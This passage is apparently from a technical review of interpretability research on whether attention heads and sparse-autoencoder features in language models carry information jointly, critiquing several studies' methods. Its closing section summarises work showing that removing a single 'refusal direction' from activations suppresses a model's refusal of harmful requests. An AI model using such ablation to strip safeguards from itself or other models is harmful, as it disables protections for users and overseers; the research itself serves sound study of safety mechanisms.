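The researchers then tested whether training the core would improve a model more than training the rest. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and updated only the more synergistic half of its heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half. They did this with both reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems from the MATH training set and learned from rewards for its answers, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate solutions from another dataset. They ran each version five times.

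With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH, with a Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, the three choices did not differ significantly.

Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5 means the difference was very consistent, but it could still be small. If accuracy varied by only 0.2 percentage points between runs, a gain of one point would give a $g$ of about 5. The researchers also reported the best of several checkpoints from each reinforcement-learning run, which inflates the scores in all three groups.

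Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two methods by arguing that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation, which any part of the network can do. But the two methods used different training data, which could also explain the contrast. The reinforcement-learning experiment is also a weak test of generalisation, because its training and test problems came from the same collection. The more synergistic half presumably contains more middle-layer heads, so its advantage could come from their position in the network.

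Some later papers draw stronger conclusions than the experiment allows. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a way of assessing AI consciousness, describes the core as "selectively strengthened" by reinforcement learning. The experiment compared accuracy after training different heads, and its reported results don't show whether the heads' synergy changed. Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them, but Pythia-1B developed its core during ordinary training on text, without reinforcement learning.

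### The same measure applied to mathematical reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same two atoms to locate reasoning, calling persistent synergy a "composition" score and persistent redundancy a "preservation" score. They recorded the lengths of the heads' outputs while models answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They state that they used a Gaussian estimate with MMI.

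Each head's final score was its composition score minus its preservation score, in bits instead of ranks. A positive score therefore means that persistent synergy exceeds persistent redundancy. Using bits improves the reporting but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because unrelated heads with predictable activity would also have positive scores.

In their main model, Qwen3-8B, the high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In the 4B and 14B versions of Qwen3, the high scores appeared from the early to the middle layers. In Llama 3.1, high- and low-scoring heads alternated across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 the pattern was broader and noisier. A summary table nevertheless marks all five models as showing the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues defend this by claiming only that the high scores lie away from the outermost layers, a prediction so loose that almost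 any pattern would satisfy it.

They also tested whether the hump depends on including attention. For each layer, they recorded the length of the MLP's output alone and the length of the combined output of the MLP and attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, the combined output gave a clear peak in the middle-to-late layers. With the MLPs alone, the scores changed gradually with depth, and synergy became stronger towards the later intermediate layers. The location of a model's synergistic core therefore depends partly on which components a researcher measures.

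In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues directly examined what the layers represent. They wrote short sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat", which has the form ABBA. Other sequences followed the same patterns with a different set of words, such as "oil pig pig oil". For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the pattern from what the layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on sequences from the other set. The classifiers worked best for layers in the interior of the network. In roughly the same layers, the word the model had just seen was harder to read out.

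This is better evidence of abstraction than the synergy scores, because the target is explicit and the test words are new. A linear classifier could also recover the abstract pattern from a layer's total output in roughly the region where heads scored highest for synergy, so synergy between heads needn't make a result hard to decode.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues removed attention heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3, accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first. They report the same general trend in the other models. They left the first and last layers intact, so damage to those layers can't explain the difference. But the random heads came from all the remaining layers, so they weren't matched by layer to the synergistic heads.

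Their own experiments on whole layers make the missing control more important. When they skipped a layer, or subtracted its contribution from the input to a later one, the disturbance tended to be largest for layers in the middle of the network. If middle layers matter more, ablating heads in any order that starts with those layers will do more damage than ablating them in a random order, whether or not the ranking reflects synergy.

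This study supports the first one because a different team, using different prompts, found a similar pattern, and high-scoring heads again mattered more than random ones. But both teams used ΦID, the lengths of the heads' outputs and the same definition of time, so the second study is not an independent check on the measure.

### Redundancy among triples of heads

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) found redundancy in every group of three heads examined. The method uses the Harsanyi dividend from cooperative game theory, which is the part of a group's value that its smaller subgroups don't account for. Under several simplifying assumptions, a group's value depends only on the joint entropy of its heads' attention patterns.

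Bouchaffra ran three models on 500 GSM8K examples. For GPT-2 and BERT, the analysis of pairs and triples used only the first layer. For each head, the record of an example was the sequence of positions that received the most attention. If $H_1$ is the entropy of one head's records and $H_{12}$ is the joint entropy for two heads, the dividends are

$$\Delta_{12} = H_1 + H_2 - H_{12},$$
$$\Delta_{123} = H_{12} + H_{13} + H_{23} - H_1 - H_2 - H_3 - H_{123}.$$

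The first is the mutual information between two heads, which can't be negative. In the general theory, a positive dividend represents synergy, but here it measures how well one head's attention predicts the other's. Two identical heads would get the highest value. If two heads were independent and the model's output depended on their XOR, the dividend would be zero, even though all their information about the output would be synergistic. Synergy between two sources is defined relative to a target, which this formula doesn't include. Bouchaffra interprets high values for pairs as redundancy.

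The second formula can detect synergy. It is O-information with the sign reversed, so a positive value means synergy dominates. Bouchaffra found negative values for every triple in all three models and concluded that the heads are redundant.

However, the numbers suggest that the sample was too small to tell. With 500 examples, the largest entropy that observed frequencies can give is $\ln 500 = 6.215$, in the natural-logarithm units that Bouchaffra uses. A head reaches this limit when its record is different for every example, which is likely when the record is a long sequence of positions. If every head reaches the limit, so does every pair and triple, and the formulas give

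$$\Delta_{12} = 6.215 + 6.215 - 6.215 = 6.215, \qquad \Delta_{123} = -6.215.$$

Almost every pair of heads in BERT had a value of about 6.215. Three heads that chose positions at random would give the same results, as long as no sequence occurred twice.

The GPT-2 results fit the same explanation. Head 1 had a lower entropy than the rest, and the lowest values for pairs were about 5.4. If the other heads and all the combinations are at the limit, any triple that includes head 1 has a dividend equal to minus that head's entropy, or about −5.4. Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2. This value seems to depend on how often head 1 repeated a sequence, and little on how the three heads are related. Gutknecht and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which all the information looks redundant because every input produces a distinct pattern in every unit.

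Bouchaffra also used the dividends to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. Each head's importance score was its own entropy plus half its mutual information with every other head in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38. Random removal sometimes did better when no more than about 12% of heads were removed. The score may be useful for making models smaller, but its success isn't evidence about synergy, because a head scores higher when it shares more information with others.

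### From heads to features and behaviours

The most these studies establish about heads is that trained models contain groups with different statistical behaviour, often arranged by depth, and that removing some groups does more damage than removing others. On Riedl and Rosas's ladder of evidence, the work on the synergistic core has detected and localised a signal. The ablations show that the heads have a causal role, but not that their synergy does.

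Because ΦID has no outside target, a high score doesn't show what the heads' joint information is about. This is the main reason the results don't extend to particular behaviours.

Some other decompositions of language models specify a target. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) both use BROJA-style definitions with two sources and an explicit target. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies PID to the practical safety question of whether a model has really lost information it was supposed to forget. An explicit target makes a result easier to interpret, but an analysis with only two sources can't show how the information is divided among a layer's many heads or features.

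*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) comes closer to linking individual heads with a behaviour. It concerns models that process images and text and sometimes describe things that aren't in the image. The method hides the visual or the language tokens and calculates how much visual and language information each head contains. It excludes heads with very little information and heads that specialise in one type of input. The remaining heads are classed as synergy heads, and the method adjusts them as the model runs.

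This is a leftover category, not a measurement of the synergy atom, so a head that simply added visual and language signals could belong to it. More importantly, the label describes how a single head combines two kinds of input, whereas the synergistic core concerns information spread over two heads. If one head combines an image with a question and carries the result by itself, a researcher who studies heads one at a time can find it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses "synergy" in another sense, for causal interactions among ten heads in GPT-2.

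We also can't infer anything about learned features from synergy between heads, because a single SAE feature may carry information that two heads carry only jointly. The classifier for patterns such as ABBA shows that a weighted sum of a layer's combined output can recover an abstract property, but it doesn't show that an SAE would learn the direction defined by those weights.

Repeating the analysis on features would remove the need to reduce a vector to its length, because a feature's strength is already a single number. But nearly all features are inactive at any given token, which makes a Gaussian estimate a poor fit. Two features that are each active once in a thousand tokens, independently of each other, would be active together only once in a million, so a sample of 60 responses with 100 tokens each would almost certainly contain no example of the combination.

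Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose using pointwise measures to find the tokens at which heads or neurons carry information jointly. This could direct researchers to specific prompts and components instead of whole layers. But to connect the results to a behaviour, researchers would still have to measure information about that behaviour, such as whether the model complies with a request, instead of information about the heads' own future activity.

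## Do the effects of attention heads and features add up?

In the later layers of language models, the effects of individual SAE features on simple behaviours nearly add up. They add up less well in earlier layers, and poorly when researchers steer a model with many features at once. Attention heads often depend on each other, so testing one head can give very different results when different heads are working. These findings concern causal effects, not information-theoretic synergy.

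### Comparing four runs

To find out whether the effects of two units add up, a researcher runs the model four times: with both units intact, with only $A$, with only $B$, and with neither. Let $f$ be a score such as accuracy, with the intact units in brackets. The interaction is

$$\Delta_{AB} = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This equals the drop from removing $A$ plus the drop from removing $B$, minus the drop from removing both. It is zero when the effects add up. The table shows three simple rules, where an intact unit counts as 1 and a removed unit as 0.

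| Score | Drop from removing $A$, $B$, both | Rise from restoring $A$, $B$, both | $\Delta_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the AND and OR cases to show that the result of a single-unit test depends on whether the unit is removed or restored. Removing one unit from an intact run reveals both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR, because the OR's other input is enough to produce the output. Restoring one unit in a disrupted run reveals the OR inputs but not the AND inputs.

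Most methods for finding circuits remove units from an intact run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that these methods tend to miss backups. They therefore test both removing and restoring every connection. A connection that matters only on removal belongs to an AND, one that matters only on restoration belongs to an OR, and one that matters both ways is additive. Because effects vary in size, the method needs matching cut-offs for the two tests, or it will mistake some additive connections for ANDs or ORs. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs joined routes with different functions that were all necessary.

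Testing in both directions takes little more work than testing in one, but it can still miss a unit that matters. Suppose the output is correct whenever at least two of three units are intact. Removing one unit from the full set changes nothing, and neither does restoring one when all three are missing.

When a word has appeared earlier in the text, induction heads attend to what followed it and help the model predict the same continuation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of seeing a sequence a second time, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, where other heads apparently compensated.

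In four models, the five heads did matter on their own. In those models, the loss from removing the five heads plus the loss from removing the rest of their group was much larger than the loss from removing the whole group. The paper describes this as overlap between the parts. It matches the AND pattern in the table rather than the pattern of two backups, because removing either part already destroys much of what the two achieve together. A ceiling on the loss could also contribute, since a model can't lose much more than all of the benefit.

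Interactions between heads may also become more important with depth. *ProxySPEX* (2025) switched off many combinations of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured its accuracy on high-school history questions, and fitted a model that included interactions. The share of the effect that came from interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, rose markedly in deeper layers. Using the fitted model to choose which heads to keep produced a more accurate reduced network than using a purely additive model.

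### What a score for each pair can hide

Many methods give each pair of units one signed number, and people read a positive number as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that this fails for the XOR of three inputs.

Suppose a model outputs $X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus X_3$, and a researcher removes an input by replacing it with a fair coin flip. The average output is then 1/2 unless all three inputs are intact. If the correct output is 1, the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is

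$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0 \quad\text{without } X_3, \qquad 1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 \quad\text{with } X_3.$$

Some pair scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, count only what the pair does without further partners, so they give 0 and fail to detect the mechanism. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average over the two situations and give 1/4. When the correct output is 0, the same calculation gives −1/4. The same mechanism therefore looks synergistic on half the inputs and redundant on the other half.

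The sign changes because we score the raw output. If we score the model's squared error instead, the averaged pair score indicates synergy on every input. But it still doesn't show that the effect needs three inputs, and a pair score of 0 still hides the effect completely.

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single number with three. Let $L(C)$ be the model's error, or another loss, when only the units in $C$ are intact. The gain from adding unit $i$ to that context is

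$$g_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\}).$$

They compare three gains: the smallest in any context, the largest in any context, and the gain when all the other units under study are missing, $g_i(\varnothing)$. The scores are

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = g_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\varnothing).$$

$U_i$ is the least the unit contributes when added to any set of other units. $R_i$ is how much of its solo contribution other units can make unnecessary, and $S_i$ is how much more it contributes when added to the most favourable set than alone. The names come from the partial information decomposition, but these quantities are differences in a model's error, not amounts of information.

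For each input to an OR, $R_i$ is 1 and the other scores are 0. For each input to an AND, only $S_i$ is positive. In the three-way XOR, each input has $U_i = R_i = 0$ and $S_i = 1/2$, which is correct because each input is useless alone but useful in combination with the others. However, the inputs to a two-way XOR get exactly the same scores. The three scores describe a unit's role, but not how many other units it needs or which ones.

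The redundancy scores also look unreliable. Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which they knew every variable's role. The method's scores had a correlation with the true roles of 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for synergy between pairs, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of single variables and 0.26 for redundancy between pairs.

### Ten heads in GPT-2

Their main test on a language model uses a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", the model should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a map of the attention heads involved. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name, and name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

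Aghilar and colleagues chose ten of these heads and ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of them intact or ablated, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They measured the model's logit (its raw output score) for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated one. They averaged this difference over 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five sets of prompts. Each head is labeled with its layer number, then its head number.

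| Head | Role | Gain alone | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
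| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The paper's main finding is that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are "nearly invisible" to patching one head at a time, yet contribute substantially in combination. This is fair for 9.9 and 4.11, whose solo gains are close to zero, but not for 10.0. Restoring 10.0 alone lowers the score by 0.235, a larger effect than the 0.222 gain from head 7.3, which the paper doesn't list as invisible. A search for only positive effects would discard head 10.0, even though it ranks sixth of the ten heads by size of effect.

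The paper equates the solo gain with an activation-patching score, but it corresponds to patching in only one direction, where a researcher restores one head while the other nine stay ablated. The AND example shows that this direction misses units that depend on partners. A name mover probably depends on them heavily, since it needs the S-inhibition heads to copy the right name. Removing each head from the intact circuit might have detected heads 9.9 and 4.11. The 1,024 runs include those cases, but the published tables don't report them separately. Testing ten heads in both directions takes only 22 runs, so the results are a better argument against testing in one direction than against testing heads one at a time.

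The synergy scores are also high partly because of how they are defined. Each one compares a single context with the best of 512, so it can never be negative, and any measurement noise pushes it up. Noise is probably a minor problem, because nearly all the scores varied little between sets of prompts. More seriously, the best context may be a combination of ablations unlike anything that happens when the model runs normally. Head 8.6 gains 1.815 in its best context, but we don't know whether it gains a similar amount in most of the others. An average over contexts, or the gain in the otherwise intact circuit, would be easier to interpret.

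The pair scores have the same weakness, since they take the largest positive and largest negative interaction over 256 contexts. One pair can therefore score highly for both synergy and redundancy. Some of the contrasts are still large enough to be informative:

| Pairs of heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
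| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The top two rows make sense because induction and S-inhibition heads do successive parts of the job, while duplicate-token and induction heads both detect the repeated name, so either can partly replace the other. The paper also describes pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but in its table synergy is higher than redundancy for both kinds of pair.

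That comparison reverses when Aghilar and colleagues extend the analysis to 26 heads, with redundancy slightly higher than synergy among both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Individual scores change even more. Head 8.6 has the largest solo gain of the original ten, at 0.467, but its gain falls to 0.017 when the other 25 heads are switched off instead of the other nine. Head 9.6's gain goes from 0.153 to −0.299. A head's solo effect therefore depends on which other heads the researcher has switched off.

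### Sixteen features at a time

Attention heads are often poor units of analysis, so SAE features allow a more direct test of feature-by-feature interpretability. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the sum of individual features' effects predicts what happens when several features are missing.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They kept some of these features, subtracted the contributions of the others, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a score $g(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features they kept. Of the 65,536 possible subsets, they tried 384 for each prompt, using 256 to fit a model and 128 to test it.

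The additive model is

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

with one number $\theta_i$ for each feature. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the score that even the best additive model can't explain:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\min_a\ \text{average of } \big(g(S) - a(S)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove that, when each feature has an independent 50% chance of staying, the residual is exactly the share of the variance due to interactions among two or more features. The part due to pairs is

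$$\frac{1}{16\,\text{Var}(g)} \sum_{i<j} \big(\text{average of } \Delta_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where the average is over all combinations of the other features. For two features whose effects add up, the residual is 0. It is 1/3 for an AND or an OR, and 1 for an XOR.

The researchers tested six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, which gives 18 settings. The behaviours were repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing numbers. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained most of the variation in every setting. The additive model's ranking of unseen combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding a term for each pair raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings.

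Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three gave worse rankings in every setting, so the pair terms didn't help merely by making the model more flexible. Pairs therefore account for much of what the additive model misses, which is encouraging for methods such as *PolySAE* that build interaction terms into the dictionary.

A correlation of 0.978 still leaves errors that could matter. Researchers often want to know whether removing a set of features will raise or lower a score. On average across the 18 settings, the additive model predicts the wrong direction for 9% of combinations, and the pairwise model for 5%.

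The additive model also has an advantage over ordinary single-feature analysis because the researchers fitted its coefficients to hundreds of combinations, so each coefficient is an average effect over many states of the other features. Removing each feature once from the intact activation will usually give different numbers. For an AND of two inputs, the best additive model leaves 1/3 of the variance unexplained. Removing each input once suggests that each is worth a full point, which predicts a score of −1 when both are missing, though the true score is 0. The resulting squared error is 4/3 of the variance, worse than predicting the average score every time. The 0.978 therefore measures how well a sum of single-feature effects can rank combinations when those effects are chosen well, rather than how well testing each feature once would do.

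The residual can also be small when many features have a large interaction. Suppose four features each add 1 point to a score, and five others add 1 point only if all five are present. This five-way interaction is worth as much as any of the four single features, but only one random subset in 32 keeps all five features. The interaction therefore contributes little to the variance, and the residual is 0.025, which is typical of the measured values. In the unmodified prompt, however, all five features are present, so the interaction adds its full point.

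### Are SAE features better than arbitrary directions?

Ma and colleagues repeated the test after rotating the coordinates. Each rotation used different directions to describe the same 16-dimensional part of the activation and kept the total contribution the same. SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated coordinates in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with rotated coordinates.

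This is good evidence that SAEs find useful units, and it shows again that the amount of interaction depends on how we describe the activation. But the advantage was sometimes tiny, as in number comparison in Mistral, where the residuals were 0.065 and 0.066. The larger gaps may partly be due to behaviours that depend almost entirely on one SAE feature. The effects will then be close to additive however complicated the later layers are, because that feature has nothing to interact with. A rotation spreads that feature's contribution over many directions, which can interact.

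Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make the effects of features more additive. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction for an effect. The residual correlated with the same mistakes at 0.27 to 0.43. Someone who needs features whose effects add up therefore has to test for additivity and can't rely on reconstruction error, the usual measure of SAE quality.

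### Early layers and larger changes

The 18 settings all use layers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through the network. Effects are much less additive in earlier layers:

| Model and behaviour | Residual in early layer | Residual in late layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeating a name | 0.298 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B, recalling a fact | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-3 4B, indirect object | 0.226 | 0.073 |
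| Llama-3.1 8B, repeating a name | 0.200 | 0.256 |

The last row is an exception. In the researchers' main comparison, the residual fell from early to late layers in eight of nine cases. It fell just as often with rotated coordinates, so better features in later layers don't fully explain the trend. A feature near the output passes through fewer nonlinear operations, so it has fewer chances to interact.

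Smaller changes are also more additive. When the researchers halved the contributions they removed, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. We would expect this from a smooth function, which is nearly linear over short distances. Including more features usually raised the residual. For comparing numbers in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20.

The test leaves out several situations in which interactions might be stronger. It includes only features that are already highly active, so it would miss a weakly active feature that switches others on or off. It changes only one token position, although later layers combine information from many positions. The behaviours are also simple enough to score from a single next token, and they may not need the model to combine different kinds of information very much.

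### Steering with 16 features at once

Feature effects were much further from additive in a steering experiment by Ma and colleagues. They took 16 features that earlier work had recommended for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each feature came from a different layer, from layer 12 to layer 30, and had a fixed steering strength. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 combinations of features.

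| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Single features only | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single features and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

An additive model therefore left almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. Someone who chose a combination by adding up the features' separate benefits could easily choose a poor one.

Results varied by subject. In engineering, the additive model ranked combinations well, with a correlation of 0.87. Adding pair terms raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but made the ranking slightly or moderately worse in economics, engineering, law and mathematics. The true best pairwise model can't have a larger residual than the best additive one, so at least some of these failures come from fitting 137 coefficients to only 512 combinations. The same kind of fitting error probably inflates the overall residuals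 too.

The steering and removal experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results differ so much. Steering adds directions that the prompt may not have activated, while the removal test takes away contributions that were already there. The steering features are also spread over 16 layers, so steering at an early layer can change the activations that later features are added to. The experiments use different scores too. Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, so two small changes to the logits might each leave the answer the same but change it together, even if their effects on the logits add up perfectly. Repeating the steering experiment with the logit of the correct answer as the score would separate this threshold effect from interactions inside the model. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, so the steering result doesn't show how features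 for harmful traits combine.

### The same feature in different contexts

Even when effects add up within a prompt, a feature may do something different in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. The researchers removed one feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how every logit in the model's vocabulary changed. If the feature always has the same kind of effect, the vectors of logit changes should point in roughly the same direction, though their sizes may differ.

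They examined two groups of features. "Value-like" features help the model recall which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word, following a made-up rule or translating from examples in the prompt.

| Features | Number analysed | Same direction in every context (approximately) |
|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 |
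| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |

Between 14% and 36% of the value-like features had effects with some simpler structure, usually limited to a few directions. Most of the others had diffuse effects or did not fit any of the study's categories.

These figures are strong evidence against assuming that a feature always pushes the output the same way, but weaker evidence against describing features one at a time. For example, a feature that helps copy an earlier word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, yet "helps copy the earlier word" could be a correct description in both. Predicting the output would also require knowing which word the rest of the network has selected, so the feature's effect depends on an interaction with other parts of the model.

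The test is also strict about what counts as the same effect, because it gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the many thousands that the model would almost never choose. A feature could reliably raise the logit of "France" and still fail the test because its small effects on irrelevant tokens vary. Looking only at plausible next tokens might reveal more consistent effects. The study also covers only one layer in the middle of one small model, and much of the model's computation happens after that layer.

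The pointer-like features matter as a group. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on a task with made-up word categories from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues don't report the accuracy lost from removing each of the nine alone, so we can't tell whether the individual losses add up to the loss from removing all nine.

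Hoang and colleagues' findings are compatible with the small residuals that Ma and colleagues report. The additive models estimate new coefficients for each prompt, so a feature could add 2 points to the score in one prompt and subtract 1 in another, and both prompts would still have a residual of zero. Explaining a single output as a sum of its active features may therefore lose only a few per cent of the variation in later layers, while a general statement about one feature's effect on the output could lose much more. Researchers could measure the second loss by estimating each feature's effect in one set of prompts and adding those effects to predict what combinations of features do in another set, but neither study does this.

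## Is safety-relevant behaviour carried jointly by several features?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether several features jointly carry a safety-relevant behaviour. To do so, a researcher would decompose the information that a model's internal units carry about such a behaviour, for example whether the model refuses a request. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a synergistic core, but they didn't measure information about an outside target. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* uses one, but it is about reasoning. The available evidence comes from probing and steering. For refusal, it shows that single directions can control the final decision. For deception and antisocial behaviour, researchers have claimed that features work together, but their experiments don't establish it.

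### Refusal along one direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, they averaged the model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation $x$ gives

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

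As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

A direction like this shows where the model represents its decision, but not how it recognised the danger. An earlier layer could hold the relevant facts in several features, which a later layer then combines into one. *Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separates recognising harm from refusing. They found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when something in the prompt had suppressed its refusal.

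### Several directions and cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one refusal direction. They used gradient descent to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

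$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. They found cones with up to five dimensions.

By definition, every direction in the cone must work alone, so a cone need not be a joint code. A simple sum could produce the same result. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations along $b_1$ and $b_2$ add up to more than 1.5, and both activations are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Removing either direction lowers the sum to 1 for a harmful request, so the model answers it. Adding 2 units along either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Every direction between $b_1$ and $b_2$ also passes these removal and addition tests, even though the later layers use only the sum, which a single direction captures.

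Wollschläger and colleagues offer better evidence of separate mechanisms. They point out that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, since removing one in an early layer can change how strongly later activations point along the other. They therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several that control refusal. Refusal therefore involves more than a single direction, but this isn't evidence of synergy, because each direction has its own effect.

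### Different reasons to refuse

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing context.

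Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in four other categories, such as requests that treated it as a person. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusal much more broadly.

Joad and colleagues also ranked SAE features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, then steered with the average direction of the top ten. Ten worked best, and smaller sets gave unstable results. This comparison can't show whether the features work together or are redundant, because averaging ten redundant features would also give a steadier signal than using one. Either way, single-feature analysis could detect these features, since the researchers found them by scoring them one at a time.

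Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals by building 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might ask for a fictional person's phone number, a real person's private number, and two harmless alternatives. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

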